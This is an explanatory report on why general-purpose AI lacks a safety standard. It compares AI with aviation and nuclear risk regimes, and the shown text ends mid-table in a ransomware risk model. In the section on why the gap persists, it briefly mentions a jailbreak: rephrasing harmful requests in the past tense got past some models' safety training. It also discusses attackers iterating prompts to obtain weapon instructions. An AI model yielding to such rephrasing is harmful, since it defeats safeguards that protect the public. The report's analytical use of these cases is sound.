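# Why general-purpose AI has no established safety standard: a comparison with other safety-critical industries

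## What a safety standard contains and what general-purpose AI lacks

A safety standard is a published set of requirements that a product must meet to be considered acceptably safe. Standards bodies and regulators have written them for products ranging from toasters to nuclear reactors. In older industries, the requirements are based on agreed ways of measuring danger, and someone other than the manufacturer usually checks the results. General-purpose AI, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has nothing comparable. No standard yet specifies how safe a model must be or what evidence would prove it, although developers can follow published guidance on managing risk, many have their own policies, and several jurisdictions have passed laws.

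### The vocabulary of risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards and risks. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the boiling water or mains current in an electric kettle. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Over the life of a kettle, a splash on the hand is fairly likely, but the burn usually heals. A fatal electric shock is extremely unlikely. An engineer who considered only likelihood or only severity would overlook one of these risks.

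ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk in this way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the guide for people who write safety standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the guide's ranking of ways to reduce risk. Changes to the product's design come first, such as making a kettle lift off its base so that no cord trails across the kitchen. Protective devices come next, such as a switch that cuts the power when the water boils. Warnings in the leaflet come last. The measures are ranked in this order because a good design stays good, whereas a switch can break and many people never read the leaflet.

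The risk that remains after all this is the residual risk. Any kettle that boils water can scald someone, so somebody has to decide how much residual risk is tolerable. An acceptance criterion is a limit on that risk, set in advance, such as a maximum temperature for the kettle's handle. Safety engineers often set two limits instead of one. Nothing justifies a risk above the upper limit, and the maker need not reduce a risk that is already below the lower one. If a risk falls between the two, the maker must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

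Assurance is justified confidence that a product meets its safety requirements, supported by evidence that others can check. Conformity assessment checks whether the product meets those requirements. For example, a laboratory heats a kettle, measures the temperature of its handle and compares the reading with the limit. The maker or an independent body may do the assessment.

### The five parts of a mature regime

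A mature safety regime joins these ideas into five parts.

| Part | What it settles | For a kettle |
|---|---|---|
| A defined system and use | What the product is, what it is for, and which misuse to expect | Boiling water at home, with children about |
| An accepted measure of risk | How to express danger so that two products compare | Handle temperature, leakage current, burns per million kettles |
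| An acceptance criterion | How much is too much | A maximum for each of these |
| A method of assurance with an independent checker | Who must show what, and to whom | A laboratory tests samples against the limits |
| Learning from incidents | What follows when something goes wrong | Reports of burns lead to a recall or a stricter standard |

Each row depends on the rows above it. A limit needs a unit, and the unit comes from the use. For example, US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, which presupposes a shared understanding of what a flight is. Without a limit to apply, a checker can only report what the maker did. Incident records then show whether the maker's estimates were accurate. If a kettle burns ten times as many people as its maker predicted, the maker got either the measurement or the assumed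 use wrong.

It also matters who sets the limit. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. In all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, weighing the technology's benefits against its harms. Manufacturers must then demonstrate that their products are suitably safe, and government or third-party inspectors check them at the start and repeatedly afterwards. Özcan found that AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves, with loosely defined triggers and no mandatory, continuous outside oversight.

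### One model, many products

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A model is the trained core, and a system is the working software around it. Developers train the model on very large collections of text, images and other data rather than programming its abilities by hand. It learns patterns that turn out to be useful for drafting contracts, writing code and answering questions about chest pain.

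A model usually reaches a hospital or a bank through other companies. The developer sells access to the model over the internet or publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced. A second company adds its own instructions, documents and software tools. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on its own examples. It then sells the resulting product to the hospital or bank, whose staff use it on patients or borrowers. The model's developer may not know that the product exists.

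In banking, the defined use applies to the bank's software, not to the AI model inside it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, has written a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Its first component is a defined purpose and permitted use, and it covers vendor risks under a separate heading. An examiner can therefore hold a bank to a stated purpose, but the model's developer made it to do nearly anything.

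This splits up the knowledge that a safety assessment needs. The developer doesn't know how the bank uses the model, and the bank doesn't know the model itself because developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves. Ziosi and colleagues found no standardised way to list which components a product depends on or who is responsible for the points where they connect.

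A good result for a model also does not carry over to the product built on it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, although their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. A company that wanted only a friendlier tone could therefore change the risk without noticing. A weakness in one model can also affect many products at once, because a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education.

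### What the existing documents require

Guidance on managing these risks does exist. The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 covers every kind of risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, adapts that approach to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets out a management system (policies, roles and reviews) for organisations that develop or use AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and added a Generative AI Profile, a companion for systems that produce content such as text and images, in July 2024.

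Ziosi and colleagues describe what these documents contain. For example, under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation determines its role in relation to the AI system, such as producer, provider or customer. The objectives listed in the standard include accountability, transparency and enough staff with AI expertise. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation identifies the people with a stake in the system, from suppliers to affected communities, and considers whether its safeguards work and how they might fail. An organisation that follows the NIST framework records why it is developing a system, and what the system has to do and in which settings.

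These provisions are sensible, but a company could follow all of them conscientiously with a model that turns out to be dangerous. They govern the organisation's conduct, and none sets a numerical threshold that a model must meet. The organisation also chooses its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. ISO 31000 defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including gains, so a company may manage its own risk very well while others are harmed.

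The AI documents can't fairly be faulted for omitting specific limits, since Guide 51 omits them too. It leaves limits such as a maximum handle temperature to the standard for the particular product, and AI lacks that lower layer of standards. NIST describes its framework as voluntary, non-sector-specific and "use-case agnostic". A text that has to serve a film recommender and a triage tool equally well could hardly state a tolerable rate of harm for either. ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 were also largely drafted before general-purpose models, and they mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems with one task.

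In the United States, NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). According to the framework's online edition, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes concerns how safe a system must be. In April 2026 the agency published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which will guide operators towards particular risk management practices. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the agency now uses in place of "artificial intelligence". The emblem on the announcement shows the same four functions as before (govern, map, measure and manage), which suggests that the framework still describes a process.

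### Why the gap persists

Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of setting a standard to the state of the science. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a reliability figure, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. One reason is that developers train models towards a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word in a text, which only partly matches what they want. Another is that a model stores what it has learned across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, so researchers often cannot trace an output to its cause. Tests before release also miss problems. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training simply by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

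The same assessment found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable. It also found few outside checks on whether companies follow their safety policies, partly because no standardised audit exists. The European Union, South Korea and California have turned some voluntary practices into legal duties, many of which concern transparency, but Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess how these laws affect actual risks.

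How much a government could do by itself depends on which of these obstacles matters more. It can appoint inspectors and require companies to admit them, but it cannot create a missing measurement by passing a law. Özcan's comparison with other industries emphasizes institutions. They do matter, but an agency that announced a limit tomorrow would still have no accepted way to tell whether a model stayed within it. A single score can also hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than anyone has, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. Discrimination and other harms to rights are hard to express as estimates at all, and there is no relevant historical record from which to calculate a rate for loss of human control over AI.

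They reviewed each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, for frontier AI, their term for general-purpose systems. They listed 39 open problems and sorted them into three types. Eight reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, 19 reflect a poor fit with established risk management, and 12 reflect a failure to apply what people already agree on. These proportions are only a rough guide because, they warn, a topic with few listed problems may be one that nobody has studied closely.

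Where consensus is missing, the remedy is mostly research. For example, nobody has settled how much access to a model outside assessors should have. Tests that look only at the model's outputs miss some risks. Access to its training data or inner workings would reveal more, but could also expose trade secrets or make the model easier to steal. It is also unclear how far a safety decision could rely on machine unlearning, a family of techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. These techniques suppress the knowledge in most situations, but determined users can bring it back with further training or well-chosen prompts.

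Other established methods work well on the systems they were designed for but fit general-purpose AI poorly. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take the design of a plant and consider, for each flow or temperature, what would happen if there were none, or more or less than the design intends. In failure mode and effects analysis, they divide a system into elements and work out how each could fail. Both methods assume parts with known jobs, such as the valves in a chemical plant, and a neural network has no obvious counterpart to these. Acceptance criteria have a similar mismatch, because established practice bases them on the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas AI companies mostly base theirs on what a model can do.

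When organisations fail to apply what is already agreed, they need incentives more than new ideas. For example, safety engineers have long included foreseeable misuse when they define a product's scope, yet most organisations that work with AI do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Ziosi and colleagues also class the difficulty of comparing different companies' risk measures as a failure to apply what is agreed. It looks more like a lack of agreement, because some companies compare a new model with human performance, some with their own previous model, and some with a competitor's.

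There is less doubt that incident reporting belongs in a safety standard, since aviation and cybersecurity have shown how to do it. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but they depend largely on voluntary reports and overrepresent cases that attracted attention. They do not share a definition of an incident, and only a small fraction of the reports lead to any visible correction. In May 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss the problem. The resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), leaves some basic questions to future work, including how to share information about incidents and how to divide responsibility between model developers, deployers and users.

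## Airliners: a numerical limit on failure and certified software

Manufacturers, airlines and regulators in commercial aviation all measure risk per flight hour. Under their shared limit, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could fly a new aircraft long enough to check that figure, and its software has no measured failure rate. Engineers therefore rely on analysis, design rules and written requirements. AI developers could use these methods only where the methods' assumptions also hold for AI.

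### Where the limit comes from

The limit goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were deciding how to certify Concorde. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency still publishes the reasoning, in guidance that accompanies EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of these, so a new design should have no more than one such accident per ten million hours. Regulators could not tell whether a design met this target until someone had analysed every system on the aircraft and added up the results. To avoid that, they assumed that about a hundred different failures could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share:

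10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

EASA describes the figure of a hundred as an arbitrary assumption. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the approach in 1982. Its current guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), keeps the Concorde values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. A limit can therefore be useful without being precise, but the regulators had an accident rate to start from, and decades of flying have since shown whether the result was good enough.

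The limit is an average over a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours. At the limit, a given catastrophic failure would have about a 9% chance of happening to at least one of them. If all hundred failures were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine accidents on average. The FAA therefore warns that the values are not accident-rate goals. It also forbids designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is. A calculated rate of one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

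Even in aviation, some risks have no numerical limit. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. It also exempts evacuation equipment, such as escape slides, from the numerical rule because evacuations vary too much to assign probabilities to them. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. An AI regulator could likewise require specific safeguards without setting a failure rate, although it is much clearer what an escape slide has to do than what an AI safeguard has to do.

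For hardware, manufacturers reach one in a billion by multiplying failure rates. Suppose an aircraft can fly on either of two hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can measure each system's failure rate from tests and service records, without having to observe both fail together. The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently, so engineers also look for events that could disable both, such as a fire, a burst tyre or the same maintenance mistake made twice.

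### Certifying software without a failure rate

The failure probabilities of two copies of a program can't be multiplied together, because both copies contain the same mistakes. An aircraft could instead carry programs written by separate teams. But in 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no experiment could show that such programs fail independently at the low rates aviation requires.

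Aviation's software standard is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA completed in 2011. Before anyone applies it, a separate safety assessment assigns the software a level from A to E, based on how a software failure would affect the aircraft. The software-testing company Rapita Systems lists the test coverage for each level in its *DO-178C Guidance* and also counts the objectives that developers have to meet.

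| Level | Worst effect of a software fault | Limit on that failure per flight hour | Objectives | Test coverage added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 | Each condition shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every decision comes out both ways |
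| C | Major: significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement runs; abnormal inputs |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 (for reference) | 26 | Every requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | None |

The limits apply to failures on the aircraft, such as losing control of its pitch. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to the software itself, but requires developers to work down from requirements to code. For example, one requirement for the whole aircraft might be that the engines' thrust reversers stay locked in flight. The developers turn this into a requirement for the software, then into requirements detailed enough to program from, then into code. They record the links between these stages so that a reviewer can trace any line of code back to the reason for it. At level A, someone other than the developer must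 check 33 of the 71 objectives.

Test coverage measures how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code. Suppose a line of code unlocks the reversers if there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the altitude is below ten feet. At level C, the tests must run that line. At level B, they must include a case in which the reversers unlock and one in which they stay locked. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome while the other two stay the same, which takes four well-chosen combinations out of the eight possible.

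Passing all these tests doesn't produce a probability of failure. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, the standard gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from the development process, because its drafters thought nobody could have confidence in the results. An FAA report from January 2018 describes NASA researchers' attempt to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. Experts agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but often disagreed about why. The researchers also found that meeting the standard shows only that software matches its requirements. This makes the software safe only if the requirements are safe, which the separate assessment is meant to establish.

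Like the AI management standards, DO-178C relies on expert judgement about good practice, but it produces more specific evidence. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can show that it has policies and reviews, whereas a company that follows DO-178C can show what a particular program must do, which code does it and which tests confirm it. According to the FAA report, the agency approves software only as part of a specific product. The researchers thought this wise because they could not judge many of the arguments without a project's details.

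### Why nobody can test their way to one in a billion

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a limit, testers have to run the system, without a failure, for so long that a system exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of getting through:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

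For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the required test time T is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would still need 340 years, and the test would have to start again after any change to the software. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem when they try to demonstrate safety through test miles.

Butler and Finelli considered a limit ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers running one copy of such a system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend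 had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and the last one alone would have taken hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They argued that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would support a somewhat stronger claim, but still not one this strong. According to Strigini (2025), Littlewood had raised the problem in the 1980s, when Airbus was promoting its computer-controlled aircraft, by asking how the company had turned a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ into a claimed fact. Airliners have nevertheless been remarkably safe, so the methods seem to work better than anyone could have proved beforehand.

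### Applying both methods to a general-purpose model

Testers can put prompts to a chatbot much faster than pilots can fly hours, and can run many copies at once. The same formula works with prompts in place of hours. If a model answers three million representative prompts without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one prompt in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail a thousand times a day. Running the test is affordable, but someone also has to decide whether each answer is correct, as Butler and Finelli pointed out about software in general. For a chatbot, that could mean three million judgements about medicine, law and other subjects.

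The result is valid only for the mix of prompts the testers sampled. Suppose 300 of the three million prompts were about drug doses for children. With no failures among those 300, testers can say only that the failure rate for such questions is probably below 1%. If a hospital builds a product for children's doctors on the same model, the relevant figure is one in a hundred instead of one in a million. The model's developer could run a new test with the hospital's prompts if it knew about the product. An airliner's use changes far less. Its flight manual sets out the conditions in which it may fly, and manufacturers have to show that its equipment works in those conditions.

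Deliberate attacks cause a different problem. Suppose that one prompt in ten million would get the model to explain how to make a weapon. Testers who tried three million random prompts would have about a 74% chance of finding none that worked. An attacker, however, can keep trying variations until one works, then publish it and reuse it as often as he likes, so the failure rate he gets can be far higher than one in ten million. Aviation's numerical limit doesn't cover deliberate attacks either, since EASA excludes sabotage from the external events in its safety analysis. But few passengers try to make an aircraft's software fail, whereas many users try this with chatbots.

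The other method, tracing requirements to code, fails earlier because it needs a list of what the software should do. Nobody has written one for a system that drafts contracts and answers questions about chest pain, and "give helpful and harmless answers" is too vague to program from. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that even conventional software depends on knowledge that its users never put into words. She recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. Experienced operators used to anticipate problems from a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked around, but nobody had thought to include these cues in the new room's specification.

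Even with a complete list of requirements, developers would have nothing to trace them to, because a model's behaviour depends on its weights and no individual weight corresponds to a particular requirement. Test coverage would also be almost meaningless, because a single prompt can run nearly all the code that operates a model. DO-178C does have objectives for checking files of parameters as well as code. Shaw gives an example of what can happen when data is not checked. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike, which had validated its last release of code in February, distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. But nobody can say what each of a model's billions of weights should be, as an engineer can for the entries in a configuration file.

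### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

Engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network meets a precise definition of safety. Researchers have done this for experimental networks of about 300 neurons that help aircraft avoid collisions. Such proofs require full access to the network and soon become impractical as networks grow. For these reasons, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical certificate instead in *Bounding the Black Box*. A regulator would set a maximum failure rate and define the range of inputs it applies to, and the developer would have to show that the system stays below that rate.

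The developer starts with an input that the system handles correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many copies slightly altered with glare, scratches or noise. For each copy, the developer records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically adjusted to follow one, the tail of the curve gives the probability that an alteration will cause a mistake. The developer repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error. The system passes if the final figure is no higher than the regulator's limit. An outside body could repeat the test without seeing inside the model, and the regulator rather than the company would decide how much risk was acceptable.

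Levy and Perl illustrate the method with automatic emergency braking and borrow aviation's limit of one in a billion, but they present this as a proof of concept and have not certified a deployed system. Their evidence for the method's accuracy comes from much higher failure rates. In one test, researchers added typing errors to text. The method estimated that the model would withstand 94.44% of the changes, and an exact count gave 94.61%. The estimate is good, but its error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

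The margin of error is also a problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious formula that works for almost any data. To get a margin as small as the limit itself with 99% confidence, a developer would need

ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples

At a million samples a second, this would take more than 70,000 years. The method could be practical for a limit such as one in a thousand, which might be acceptable for a product whose mistakes are easy to correct.

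Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee holds only if the developer samples representatively and the scores follow a bell curve. Language models' scores often don't follow one when the text contains typing errors. The certificate also doesn't cover attackers or unfamiliar inputs, and the paper leaves the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. The proposal is therefore better suited to a product with a defined task, where a regulator can say which inputs to expect.

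Someone would still have to choose the limit. Levy and Perl describe aviation's figure as the outcome of decades of expert deliberation and call for a similar public process for AI. The FAA guidance describes a more modest process, in which British regulators started from an observed accident rate and set the limit so that new aircraft would do no worse. Many uses of AI have no observed accident rate to start from.

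### Accident investigation and AI incident databases

Aviation has a measured accident rate because investigators examine crashes thoroughly. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes is normally responsible for investigating, and the sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. Flight recorders preserve the aircraft's movements and the pilots' conversation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, can demand evidence from the manufacturer and the airline. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, and the FAA can then require a repair on every aircraft of that type.

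AI has no equivalent. Voluntary collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, and an article about dangerous advice from a chatbot rarely includes the whole conversation, the version of the model or any instructions another company had added. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the product. The database also doesn't measure how much AI systems are used, as flight hours do for aircraft. Ten reports could come from a thousand conversations or from a billion, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. AI companies have much of the missing information, and some new laws require them to report the most serious incidents.

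### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regime can have all these parts and still fail. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

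Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, not a catastrophic one, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. A major failure is allowed to be 10,000 times more likely than a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply to it, so Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor at a time. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the many other cockpit warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change.

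MCAS did what its requirements called for. Nine months before the first crash, the FAA report on DO-178C had described in general terms how developers who follow the standard may correctly implement bad requirements. Levy and Perl repeat a claim from 2011 that no commercial aircraft has crashed because certified software failed. Even if that remains literally true, certified software can still endanger passengers by correctly carrying out a dangerous instruction.

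Boeing misjudged how dangerous a failure of one function on one aircraft would be, even though it knew what the function was for. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to classify the same error separately for many uses, since a wrong answer about a drug dose is harmless in a pub quiz but could be fatal in a hospital. The developer would also have to guess, as Boeing did, whether the person in charge would notice the error in time.

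After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, but allowed the aircraft to keep flying. It grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and lifted the order 20 months later. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document certain failures more clearly, along with how quickly pilots respond to them. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer that relies on pilots to deal with a failure should verify that they will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time.

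## Nuclear power: calculating the risk of accidents that have not happened

Aviation regulators could start from a measured accident rate, but nuclear regulators in the early 1970s could not, because no large power reactor had melted down. Engineers can instead calculate the chance of a meltdown from smaller failures that do happen, such as a pump that won't start. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The US nuclear regulator took about twenty years to make it general policy, mainly because of doubts about the numbers used in the calculation. Researchers have recently begun to apply PRA to AI, where there is even more reason to doubt the numbers.

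### From a broken pipe to an accident frequency

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it needs constant cooling. Suppose a small pipe breaks and cooling water escapes, which analysts call the initiating event. In this invented example, it happens once in 1,000 years of operating one reactor.

An event tree follows what could happen next. Emergency pumps should start and replace the lost water. If they don't, the operators may still connect a backup supply in time. The fuel melts only if the pumps and the operators both fail.

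To find out how often the pumps fail, analysts draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back to its possible causes. There are two pumps, and one is enough. Each fails to start once in 100 attempts, so both fail about once in 10,000. But both also get their electricity from the same switchboard, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that neither pump runs is therefore about

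(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011

If the operators fail to connect the backup one time in ten, the frequency of this accident is

0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year

or once in about nine million years. A real assessment repeats this for every initiating event that the analysts can think of and adds up the results. It may then estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

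The switchboard causes ten of every eleven pump failures in this example, so an analyst who overlooked it would underestimate the probability of the accident by a factor of eleven. Including the switchboard shows that a third pump would hardly help, whereas a separate switchboard for each pump would make the accident about nine times less likely. That conclusion would hold even if pipes broke ten times as often as the analyst assumed.

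As in aviation, equipment failure rates come from tests and service records, but human error is harder to predict. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, has criticised reactor assessments for assuming that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

### Twenty years from study to policy

US regulators originally required a reactor design to withstand a chosen set of accidents, with generous margins and several layers of protection. They did not use probabilities, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes their approach as conservative and qualitative. Physical barriers were supposed to contain even the worst accident, but in 1966 experts realised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach them, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment* by the AI research group SaferAI. Regulators then had to argue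 that meltdowns were very unlikely, so they needed to estimate the probability of one.

*The Reactor Safety Study*, by Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the NRC's predecessor, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that reactors were safe. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the agency's staff led a three-year study that cost $3 million. Their report, WASH-1400, published in 1975, estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified, and critics attacked it so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

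Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but were certain that the study had understated its margins of error. They couldn't tell by how much, or even whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study made reactors look too safe in some ways, such as by poorly treating events that disable several systems at once, but too dangerous in others, because it gave operators little credit for improvising. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama illustrates both problems. It damaged the cables of many safety systems, but the operators kept the fuel cool with other pumps. Frank von Hippel, one of the group's seven members, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience had already shown.

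The NRC disowned the executive summary of WASH-1400 in early 1979. Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

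The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers but not its estimate of how likely a core melt was. US power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then. At the study's rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of having one within 400 is about 2%. Nevertheless, both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of PRA. By 1982 the NRC's chairman described it as important for licensing reviews, new designs and inspections. Wellock attributes PRA's acceptance partly to a change of purpose, because engineers could use it to make reactors safer once nobody was using it to prove that they were extremely safe.

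In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, and in 1991 it published an improved assessment of five plants. Its *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) made PRA general policy, but only to complement the older engineering rules and only as far as the methods and data allowed. The agency still thought the industry's studies of individual plants were too inconsistent to be a complete basis for its decisions.

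### How much nuclear risk is acceptable

The British limits in this table come from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's Safety Assessment Principles and follow the ALARP approach, so each has an upper and a lower value.

| Country | Risk | Limit or goal per year |
|---|---|---|
| US | Someone living near a plant dies soon after an accident there | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million |
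| US | Someone living near a plant dies of cancer caused by it | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 |
| US | A reactor's core suffers damage | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK | A person outside the site dies because of an accident there | Upper: 1 in 10,000; lower: 1 in 1 million |
| UK | An accident at the site kills 100 people or more | Upper: 1 in 100,000; lower: 1 in 10 million |

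The first two US goals, from 1986, express a judgement that a plant should add very little to the risks its neighbours already face. PRA is needed only to check whether a plant meets them. The core-damage figure is a later benchmark that is easier to calculate. A hundred reactors exactly at that level would average one damaged core a century. The NRC uses its safety goals to judge rules for the whole industry, but in 1995 it declined to use them for licensing decisions about individual plants.

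A regulator could set a similar limit for AI-assisted cybercrime, such as a small percentage of the losses businesses already suffer. Someone would then have to calculate how much AI adds to those losses.

### Adapting the method to AI

Analysts first have to decide what to put in the tree, because an AI model has no pumps or switchboards. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) offers a procedure, summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026). Assessors go through a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can access and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from an ability to a harm, and backward from a harm to whatever would make it possible. For example, they might start with a city-wide power cut and work out which skills and computer access an AI system would need to cause one. They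 place each risk in a band rather than giving it an exact probability, and record their assumptions.

Campos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose that a developer first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which test scores would signal danger and how strong its safeguards must be once a model reaches them. To do this, the developer needs a way to convert test scores into estimates of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a six-step method for this, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

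### One model: ransomware against small businesses

The first two steps are to choose a scenario and divide it into factors. In one of the nine scenarios, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public web software. The gang steals the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The expected damage per year is the number of such gangs, times the number of attacks each one attempts per year, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage from a successful attack.

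The third step is to estimate these factors for a world without useful AI.

| Factor | How Murray and colleagues estimated it | Best estimate | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | Share of about 700 known or assumed ransomware affiliates | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attacks per gang per year | Between a workload estimate (150) and past records (350) | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | Chances of completing each stage, multiplied | 6.4% | Separate range for each stage |
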